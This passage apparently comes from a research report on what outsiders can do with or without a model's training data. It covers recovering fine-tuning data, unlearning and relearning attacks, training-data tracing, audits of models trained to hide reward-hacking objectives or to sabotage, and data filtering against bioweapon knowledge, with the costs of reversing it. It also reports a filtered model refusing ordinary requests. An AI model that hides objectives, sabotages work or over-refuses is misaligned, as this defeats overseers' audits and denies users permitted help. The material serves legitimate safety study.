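A substitute corpus can also make forgetting look milder than it is. With fixed replay, the larger Qwen model's error on held-out Nemotron text rose by only 0.027, compared with 0.130 for the Nemotron model. This was probably because Qwen was learning Nemotron's corpus for the first time, which offset some of the damage. Qwen is unlikely to have kept its old abilities so much better, since it lost more accuracy on the tests. Outsiders cannot measure its error on held-out text from its own corpus, so they have to rely on tests of particular abilities and may miss a loss that no test covers.

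### Approximating fine-tuning data

A developer's fine-tuning data is often secret too, and it is a much easier target than the corpus. It may be thousands of times smaller, and the developer may have published the model both before and after the fine-tuning. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use the difference between the two versions to search public text for a replacement. Their method, SELECT, works as follows:

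1. Take the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, and after it, θ_f. The difference θ_f − θ₀ shows in which direction the secret data moved the model.
2. Collect a pool of public texts and have the finished model label them. If it sorts news stories by topic, for instance, it assigns a topic to each text.
3. For each labelled text x, calculate the step that training on it would cause, −∇L(θ₀; x). To save computing power, SELECT does this only for the last layer of the network and compresses the result.
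4. Repeat the calculation at several points on the straight line between θ₀ and θ_f, which stand in for the intermediate versions that the developer didn't publish.
5. Build up a set B of texts, one at a time, so that their combined step points as nearly as possible in the right direction. In the simplest version, that means making Σ −∇L(θ₀; x) · (θ_f − θ₀) as large as possible over the texts in B.
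6. Fine-tune the original model on B.

The texts have to be chosen as a set. When Morris and colleagues picked the texts with the best individual scores, they got many near-copies of the same text, and models trained on them were worse than models trained on randomly chosen texts.

The tests of SELECT used GPT-2 models with 355 million weights, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of one classification task. SELECT chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia, none of which were in the true training data.

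| Task | Random choice | SELECT | True data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| DBPedia (14 subjects) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

The pool of texts explains IMDB's difficulty better than the number of categories does. Morris and colleagues suggest that DBPedia and IMDB are harder because they have more categories, but IMDB has only two. Few Wikipedia passages read like film reviews, and when they searched a pool of other IMDB reviews, accuracy rose to 75.6%. A pool of reviews from another film site gave 67.5%. The method can find a good substitute only if someone has published one. Part of the remaining gap must come from comparing 1,000 chosen texts with 10,000 true ones.

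In another test, they fine-tuned Llama models on general documents and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each point. For the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity was 3.31 after fine-tuning on randomly chosen text, 2.30 on text chosen by SELECT, and 2.01 on the true data. By two measures of similarity, SELECT's text was hardly any closer to the true data than the random text was. But its effect on the model was similar to that of the true data, which is what matters for modifying a model.

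SELECT cannot do the same for a pretraining corpus. Developers rarely publish the random weights that pretraining starts from, and a straight line from those weights to the finished model is a very poor approximation of the path training took over trillions of tokens. The method also cannot be used on fine-tuning data if the developer publishes the chat model without its base model.

Another approach is to get the fine-tuning examples from the finished model. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted the fully open OLMo 2 so that it wrote questions and answers like those in its post-training. They could check the output against the real data, which is public. Hardly any of it matched a real example word for word, but they found at least ten times as many close matches when they compared meanings. Often the model had reproduced a real problem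 with a few numbers changed.

Barbero and colleagues then trained a base model with 7 billion weights on about 930,000 of these generated examples and compared it with one trained on the true set. Across eight standard tests, the model trained on generated examples averaged 49.7% and the other averaged 50.9%. The first model did better at school mathematics problems (78% against 74%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%), probably because too few of the generated examples covered that skill. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5, clean the generated data, which may account for some of the success. Even so, a developer that publishes a finished model while keeping its post-training data secret seems to be giving away most of that data's value.

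### Memorised documents

Models memorise some documents from their corpora. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have trained on. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least one in a thousand, which almost never happens by chance. No passages from books published after the models' training met this threshold, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

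Most models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average, but it had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost completely. Cooper and colleagues got a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book by giving the model its first few words. They could not extract even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, from any of the models.

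Extracting memorised text matters a great deal in copyright cases, but it is of very little use to someone who wants to modify Llama. The texts that a model memorises in full tend to be famous ones that appear many times on the web, so an outsider could get them elsewhere. Models mostly do not repeat the obscure or private material that makes a corpus hard to replace. The person extracting a book also needs a copy of it to begin with, unless a few opening words are enough to prompt the model.

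A 2026 study of two models with public data, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that models rarely copy their training data when the prompt doesn't include the beginning of a document. With general prompts, fewer than about one output in 5,000 was a full match of 50 tokens or more. Even when the prompt was the real opening of a document from its corpus, one of the models, Comma, continued it correctly in only about 2% of attempts. Self-generated replay therefore succeeds without recovering documents. The model writes new text of the same kind, which appears to be enough to prevent forgetting.

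### Estimating the mixture

Outsiders can use a model's tokenizer to estimate some of the undisclosed proportions of languages and types of text in the training data. Most developers build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer includes a list of these merges in the order they were made. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge is a semicolon followed by a new line, which is common in computer code and rare elsewhere.

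Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turn each join into a constraint on the mixture. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i, such as French or code, and let cᵢ(p) be how often the pair p occurs in a public sample of that category. If the tokenizer joined the pair m at some step, m must have been the most common pair at that point, so

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p

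Thousands of joins give a very large number of these inequalities, and a standard optimisation method finds the shares that come closest to satisfying them all. This method estimates that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with about 3% for GPT-3.5's. It also estimates that about 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code.

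The estimates are accurate when the public samples resemble the secret text, with a typical error of about 0.015 percentage points in tests with ten languages. The error rose to about 1.7 points when Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers built from general web pages, but the estimates were still good enough to tell a major language from a minor one.

However, the method describes the tokenizer's data, and a developer may have trained the model on something else. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama's corpus, but the method estimates 23% from the tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues think Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Meta copied the first 100,000 joins in Llama 3's tokenizer from OpenAI's, so most of it reveals nothing about Meta's data. Developers can also keep a tokenizer private, as Anthropic did from Claude 3 onwards. The results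 are also coarse. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) points out that they cover whole languages, subjects or sources and give no estimate for individual tokens.

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of text types in a model's training data from the text the model generates, so it requires neither the tokenizer nor the weights. The researchers generate text from neutral prompts and sort it with a separate classifier. Because the classifier makes mistakes, they first measure how often it confuses each category with every other and record the rates in a table, C. If π is the true mixture of the generated text, the classifier's output should be p̄ ≈ Cᵀπ, which they solve for π. They use π as an estimate of the training mixture, assuming that a model generates each kind of text in roughly the proportion in which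 it appeared in the training data.

Some models have published mixtures, so the estimates can be checked against them. With six broad categories, such as web pages, code and books, the estimated and real mixtures overlapped by 79% to 95%. With 17 categories the overlap was 62% to 66%, and for one of those models a simpler method came within about three points. With 87 programming languages it was only 30%. The user also has to supply the list of categories, so the method won't reveal a kind of text missing from the list.

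A similar estimate is possible for fine-tuning data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, much as SELECT does, but estimates each category's share of the data instead of choosing texts. The average error was about 5 percentage points per category for BERT, an older language model, and 10 for GPT-2, compared with about 15 for guessing that all categories had equal shares. The researchers tested only small models on labelled datasets with up to ten categories, and they could draw samples from the same source as the secret data, which an outsider often can't.

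An estimated mixture is most useful for planning. Someone adding Hindi to a model might learn from it that the corpus probably contained very little Hindi, or use it to decide how much code to include in replay. It doesn't show how the developer filtered the text, and two corpora with the same shares of code and web pages can differ greatly in quality. Replay text matched to the estimate might still work better than a borrowed corpus used unchanged. For example, Qwen might keep more of its reasoning ability when trained on German if the replay text matched an estimate of Qwen's own mixture, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power could test that without Alibaba's help.

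## Which repairs and checks need the corpus itself?

Replay needs only the right kind of text, but other tasks depend on exactly which documents the developer used. A similar corpus is little help in removing a document's influence, finding out where a false statement came from, or checking whether training gave a model a hidden flaw.

### Removing the influence of particular documents

Suppose a developer discovers that its corpus contained private medical records. To remove their influence exactly, the developer needs a model that training without those records could have produced. The only way to get one is to delete the records from the corpus and train again from the start. The developer can't subtract the records from the finished weights, because every training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced.

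A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens) arithmetic operations. For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and calculating the adjustments takes roughly twice as much work again. For a model with 8 billion weights:

| Job | Tokens | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
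| Retraining without the records | 15 trillion | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Further training on new text | 200 million | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Retraining takes 75,000 times as much computation as training the existing model on as much new text as Kotha and Liang used to improve Llama's Basque. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 57 years to retrain the model, but less than seven hours to train it on the new text. Retraining takes nearly the same amount of computation whether one record is deleted or a million, because the model has to go through all the remaining text again.

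A developer with good records can sometimes avoid repeating the whole training run. If the first of the documents appeared after 12 trillion tokens, the developer can return to a checkpoint from just before then and repeat only the last 3 trillion, at a fifth of the cost. To do this, the developer needs the checkpoint, the corpus and the order of the training text. The developer also has to search the corpus for copies and quotations of the documents, since these would teach the model the same things.

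Even retraining a model without the sentences that support a fact may not stop it from revealing that fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed every sentence that named both halves of a fact, and those that named only one half if that name was fairly rare. The model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The model trained without the supporting sentences got 261 of those wrong and the other 400 or so right. It presumably inferred some of them from related facts or guessed a typical answer.

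Since retraining costs so much, researchers have developed approximate methods, which they call unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the aim as removing the influence of chosen "forget data" while preserving performance on the remaining "retain data". One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step for the forget data:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ; x_forget) − ηλ∇L(θ; x_retain)

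Approximate unlearning doesn't require the corpus. It trains the model to get worse at predicting the text it should forget while staying good at predicting other text, and a weight, λ, sets the balance between these goals. An outsider can do this with a copy of the document to be forgotten and some ordinary text.

Unlearning methods of this kind often don't work very well. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that they suppress knowledge without erasing it. It cites one experiment in which specially constructed prompts recovered 54% of what a model had supposedly forgotten, and others in which a little fine-tuning on related but harmless text brought the knowledge back. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "forgotten" private information could still be recovered, without further training, from the probabilities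 a model gave to possible next tokens. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that the usual scores give a false sense of security because they are based on straightforward questions, and a model may still answer rephrased ones.

Some of these tests may exaggerate the problem. *SoK* points out that one prompt-search method is powerful enough to make a model produce text it never learned, so a successful attack doesn't always mean that the knowledge remained. Unlearning methods are also improving. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods mostly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and that further training easily reverses those changes. The paper's new method alters the minor components instead, and it resisted relearning substantially better on three datasets.

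Exact removal is the clearest example of a change that only the developer can make. But developers of large models have little reason to retrain a model just to remove a few documents, because they can leave them out of the next model at almost no extra cost. They probably do this far more often than they retrain an old model. A public corpus matters more for small models. Retraining a model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or five weeks on the single chip above, which a university could easily afford.

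### Tracing an answer to its source

When a model says something false, the person repairing it would like to know which text taught it to. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built a tool called OLMoTrace that searches the complete training data of its OLMo models for passages that also appear in a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, leaving out stretches that are part of a longer match.
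2. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones. To identify them, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and picks those with the lowest products.
3. It retrieves up to 10 training documents for each.
4. It ranks the documents by how well they match the whole question and answer.

The data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, too much to read through for every question. Ai2 therefore built an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds on a server with 40 terabytes of storage and no specialised AI chips. The same method would work for any model, but only for someone who has all of its training data.

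The most useful repair so far was a small change to post-training data. Liu (2025) reports in *Going beyond open data* that an OLMo model with 13 billion weights claimed its knowledge ended in August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples, and Ai2 removed text about knowledge cutoffs from the post-training data of its 32-billion-weight model. This kind of repair requires only the post-training data, not a public pretraining corpus. For the larger model, the post-training data came to 1.6 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of its total training tokens.

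Tracing can also show that a model may have memorised an impressive answer. When OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem, one of its calculations, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in its post-training data. GeekWire describes a similar search for the sum 36 + 59. Anthropic had traced Claude's answer to a complicated process inside the model, but Ai2 found the sum and its answer several times in OLMo's training data, so GeekWire suggests that a model might just be repeating an answer it had seen. That is possible, but a match in OLMo's data is weak evidence about Claude, which learned from a different corpus that nobody outside Anthropic can search.

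Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document isn't necessarily the cause of an answer. The tool also misses text that a model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool did poorly on code snippets longer than about 15 tokens if someone had renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

Training-data attribution tries to measure cause directly. It asks how an answer would change if the developer retrained the model without a particular text. Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. For a training text z and an output q, the score is

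I(z, q) = ∇L(θ; q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ; z)

where H is the curvature of the error, as in the earlier account of forgetting. The score is high if training on z moves the weights in a direction that also makes q more likely. H⁻¹ gives more weight to the flat directions, in which the same push moves the model further. For a large model H is far too big to calculate, so every practical method approximates it.

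Sindlinger and colleagues could test these methods well because they knew which sentences had taught their models a fact or a grammatical rule. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of the right kind. The best method reached 86% for one construction ("there are few cars") but only 30% for words such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search got all ten right. For facts, no method exceeded 35%. With the Wikipedia model, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, for example Paris but not France.

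Such sentences aren't necessarily mistakes. They are far more common than sentences that state the whole fact, and a model may learn from them which answers are likely. But a developer can't tell from them which documents to delete. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers filtered or reweighted the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) likewise describes explaining a model as the distinctive value of attribution, and notes that the texts that have influenced it most aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the whole matter "a fundamental open problem".

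An outsider without the corpus can calculate influence scores for public text. These would show which texts push the model towards a behaviour, but not whether the developer trained the model on them. The developer can limit the search to its own training documents and, for a small model, confirm the result by retraining. For a large model, the developer still has an advantage in tracing behaviour to documents, but it is limited because the methods are imprecise.

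### Looking for hidden flaws

People often cite an exercise Anthropic ran in March 2025 as evidence for giving auditors more access. Its researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective when asked. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those teams had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

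This result can't show how much the data contributed, because the successful teams had both the data and the weights. With only one team in the other group, skill or luck might also explain the difference. The data was also unlike an ordinary pretraining corpus. The researchers had planted the objective partly by training the model on documents written for the purpose, so a search could find specific documents that described it. An ordinary flaw might instead come from a slight tendency spread over millions of web pages.

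Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and that running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings, which require the weights, and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to success. This supports the idea that the data helped in its own right, but the success rates may be too high because Anthropic had used this exercise to develop the agents.

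Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, separated the two kinds of access. They studied a developer that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch those who do so for harmful purposes. An AI agent audited eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each, with different sets of tools. No single example in the harmful datasets looked dangerous. The table gives the share of harmful jobs that the agent caught when at most 1% of its audits of harmless jobs raised an alarm:

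| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| The data and questions to the models | 20.3% |
| The data, questions, and a safety test the agent could adapt | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The data was most useful for guiding tests. A model might behave badly only when a prompt had a certain form, and the agent could find that form in the examples and use it in the safety test. The figures are rough, because a 1% limit allows only one false alarm in 100 audits and adding a tool sometimes lowered the score. But asking questions without the data was nearly useless.

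Later audits have identified hidden behaviours without using training data. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the test model to continue, and needed neither weights nor training data. Tools that used the weights were less successful. No agent could search the training data, so the study didn't measure how much that would have helped.

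One of its cases suggests that an auditor can sometimes glimpse the training data through the model itself. Some test models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When a tool made one of these models write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training examples. This helped the agent identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Self-generated replay relies on the same ability. But the method worked much less well on models trained more strongly not to confess, and a real flaw may not leave such an obvious trace.

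In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a researcher to distinguish three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work from two that didn't. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours by reading records of their behaviour, which an automated tool had collected in about 2,100 test conversations per model. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the automated summaries alone would have exposed only one of them.

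Auditors can also probe a model by changing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples. This revealed hidden behaviours even though the auditor didn't know what triggered them, and the examples didn't have to resemble those behaviours closely. An outsider could do this with an open-weight model whose corpus is secret, but so far it has worked only in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it thoroughly with other methods.

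Auditors may also be able to substitute one resource for another they lack. Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to a model's internal workings, the number of questions it could ask, and its computing power. More questions and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a false answer. The study did not vary access to training data, which would be a natural next experiment.

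### What users can't verify even with the corpus

All of these uses assume that the corpus a developer publishes is the one it trained on. Zingg and colleagues argue that users have no practical way to verify this. A user can check open-source software by compiling the published source and comparing the result with the published program, bit by bit. To check a model this way, the user would have to pay for a complete training run, and the weights would differ even if the developer had been honest, because current training methods don't produce exactly the same result twice. A dishonest developer could therefore publish a clean corpus alongside weights trained on something else.

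Researchers have proposed several solutions:

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | The developer keeps records of the training run for others to check | Not robust enough |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer supplies a mathematical proof that it followed the stated procedure | Too expensive for the developer |
| Verifiable training | Others repeat the calculations in a way that gives matching results | Works for models with about 1 billion weights, but costs the checker a lot |
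| Attested training | Secure hardware signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights | Works only for small models and fine-tuning so far; users must trust the hardware maker |

A second difficulty is the size of the corpus. Zingg and colleagues consider current corpora too large for people or automated tools to inspect closely enough, especially since a few planted documents can give a model a hidden behaviour. Anyone who found such documents couldn't easily prove that the developer had planted them, because an outsider might have put them on the web for the developer to collect. Having Claude Fable 5.2 read OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens once would also cost about $37 million at Anthropic's list price. Cheaper models could do a first pass for much less, so this obstacle will probably shrink.

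Finding a flaw doesn't mean anyone can fix it. A software patch usually changes a few lines of code, but unlearning and fine-tuning are unreliable ways to repair a model, and sometimes they only make the flaw harder to detect. Retraining is dependable but so expensive that Zingg and colleagues doubt developers will do it after each discovery. Repaired models are also hard to distribute. Open-weight models don't update automatically, and a new version may not suit someone who has already fine-tuned the old one. People who exploit the flaw to misuse the model against others will keep the old version.

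Zingg and colleagues conclude that users must still trust the developer even when everything is published. They suggest that open weights alone may be best for people who want to run and customise a model themselves, since the data would be of limited use for checking safety.

This is a strong argument against treating a public corpus as proof of honesty, but a weaker one for thinking that outsiders gain little from it, because most flaws are honest mistakes. Ai2 had no reason to deceive anyone about its model's knowledge cutoff, and checking the data led directly to the error. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes an outside team that used OLMo's openness to show that models' stated cutoff dates often don't match their actual knowledge. Data also helped the agents that audited fine-tuning jobs, though they read small datasets rather than trillions of tokens.

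Zingg and colleagues list several checks that open data makes possible. Anyone can search a public corpus for the questions in a standard test to find out whether a model earned a high score by training on the answers. Regulators can check whether a developer took enough care to remove hazardous material. A developer could also allow many of the same checks by showing its corpus to a regulator or auditor in confidence. The auditor would still have to take the developer's word that the weights came from that corpus, and other people would have to trust the auditor.

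Attested training could change this balance by producing a signed record that includes a fingerprint of the data, so the developer couldn't substitute another corpus afterwards. But members of the public can check that fingerprint only if they have the data, so a developer that kept its corpus secret couldn't offer them the same assurance. Zingg and colleagues expect open data to become much more valuable to users if the method works for leading models, and recent chips that extend secure hardware to AI training may make that possible soon.

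## Does leaving material out of the corpus limit later modification?

Data filtering withholds text from the model rather than from the public. It provides the clearest experimental evidence that control over data can limit modification, because researchers can pretrain the same model with and without certain documents, then measure how much further training the filtered version needs to match the unfiltered one.

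Developers have turned to filtering training data because outsiders can easily undo refusal training and unlearning once the weights are public. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that others had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues expected a model that had never learned a subject to be much harder to change.

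### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions that experts wrote on related but harmless subjects. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material.

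Their full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents.
2. A small language model, trained to recognise the subject, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The two stages together added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. Many of these documents were harmless. A milder version used the word list alone for pretraining and both stages for the final phase.

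| Model | Weapons-related questions, multiple choice | The same subject, options not shown together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either kind of question. The second kind tests knowledge better, because a model that sees all the options can often pick the right one from its wording. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the second kind. Their general abilities hardly changed.

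O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. The test was demanding because the further training used the same collection of documents from which the researchers had built their word list, and few outsiders would have text that matched the missing material so closely.

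Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining. Someone who adapts a filtered model for an unrelated purpose is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents still exposed the models to biological terms.

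### What it costs to put the knowledge back

*Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering makes one kind of modification harder, but the obstacle is small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about one for every 1,800 used in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were available. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at very little extra cost.

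The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. However, an outsider can still teach the model that ability.

O'Brien and colleagues expect specialist text to be scarcer than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and from this they infer that a good training set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. This estimate is very rough, because the $200,000 covered test questions as well as documents, and nobody has measured how good the text must be. But hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute.

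If the text is scarce, filtering gives the developer an advantage. The developer has already found and sorted the removed documents and can train the model on them, while an outsider has to collect similar ones first. This advantage doesn't require a secret corpus. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code and linked to the text collections they used for training, but they did not release their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", which apparently means the documents they removed.

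Publishing a filtered corpus lets people study what a model learned, but publishing the removed documents would also give them a ready-made dataset for reversing the filter. Withholding those documents offers only limited protection if they come from the open web, as they did here. Others can still find them, though they have to do the sorting themselves.

Instead of training the model, an outsider may be able to supply the missing material in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented this and worked well alongside filtering. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage at once. The danger may be limited, because a person who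 can find the right passage can also read it without a model.

The same weakness could be useful to developers of closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive documents only for trusted users, which would let the company decide who gets the missing knowledge.

### Stronger filters

Removing whole documents discards useful text if only a few sentences in each are unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

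They tried two ways of filtering tokens. In one, the model could read the medical tokens in a document, but the training program skipped them when it adjusted the weights. In the other, the program also replaced them with a blank marker, so the model never saw them. With blank markers, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. Token filtering and document filtering both had a greater effect on larger models.

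Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical articles until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared the amount of text this took with the amount needed to undo a leading unlearning method. These are the results for models with 1.8 billion weights:

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.5× |
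| Skipping medical tokens in training | 3× |
| Replacing medical tokens with blanks | 13× |

Removing documents had much less effect here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differed in subject, models and measure of recovery, so the reason isn't clear, but the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't hold for all document filtering.

A developer can also train a model to be bad at a subject during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal training on a filtered corpus with gradient ascent, the reversed training step used in unlearning. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If that ratio also held for the *Deep Ignorance* models, reversing the safeguard would still cost at most about $2,000 in computing. Finding 20 times as much specialist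 text could be much harder than paying for the computing.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer confines knowledge of a subject to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before releasing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users. Like filtering and suppression, confining the knowledge has to happen during pretraining, so only those who can afford to pretrain a model can choose to do it.

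### Knowledge, attitudes and what developers report

Filtering has worked less reliably against bad behaviour than against specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two groups that removed toxic or other harmful text and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

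They suggest that a developer can remove most sources of a precise scientific fact because few documents contain it. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special knowledge, and a model may even need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

A filtered model can still learn to refuse questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained several models to refuse medical questions. The model that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They think this is because it only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

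In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering training data can build durable safeguards when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field, but apparently not when it targets narrow scientific topics or general attitudes. They also cite an OpenAI study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, such as attacking computer systems from defending them. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data raises this question.

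Secrecy makes such claims hard to assess. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. People can test an open-weight model's knowledge and try to retrain it, but without the corpus or a good description of the filter, they can't tell why a safeguard worked or failed.

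The same technique can remove information that is merely inconvenient. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment research is unintentionally building tools for censors, notes that simple word lists can remove particular facts or historical events. Removing a viewpoint takes more sophisticated software, though language models are making that easier. If someone filters a public dataset, developers who train on it may unknowingly reproduce the omission in their models. An outsider could probably use published histories to teach a model about a missing event, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

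### Models trained on DNA and proteins

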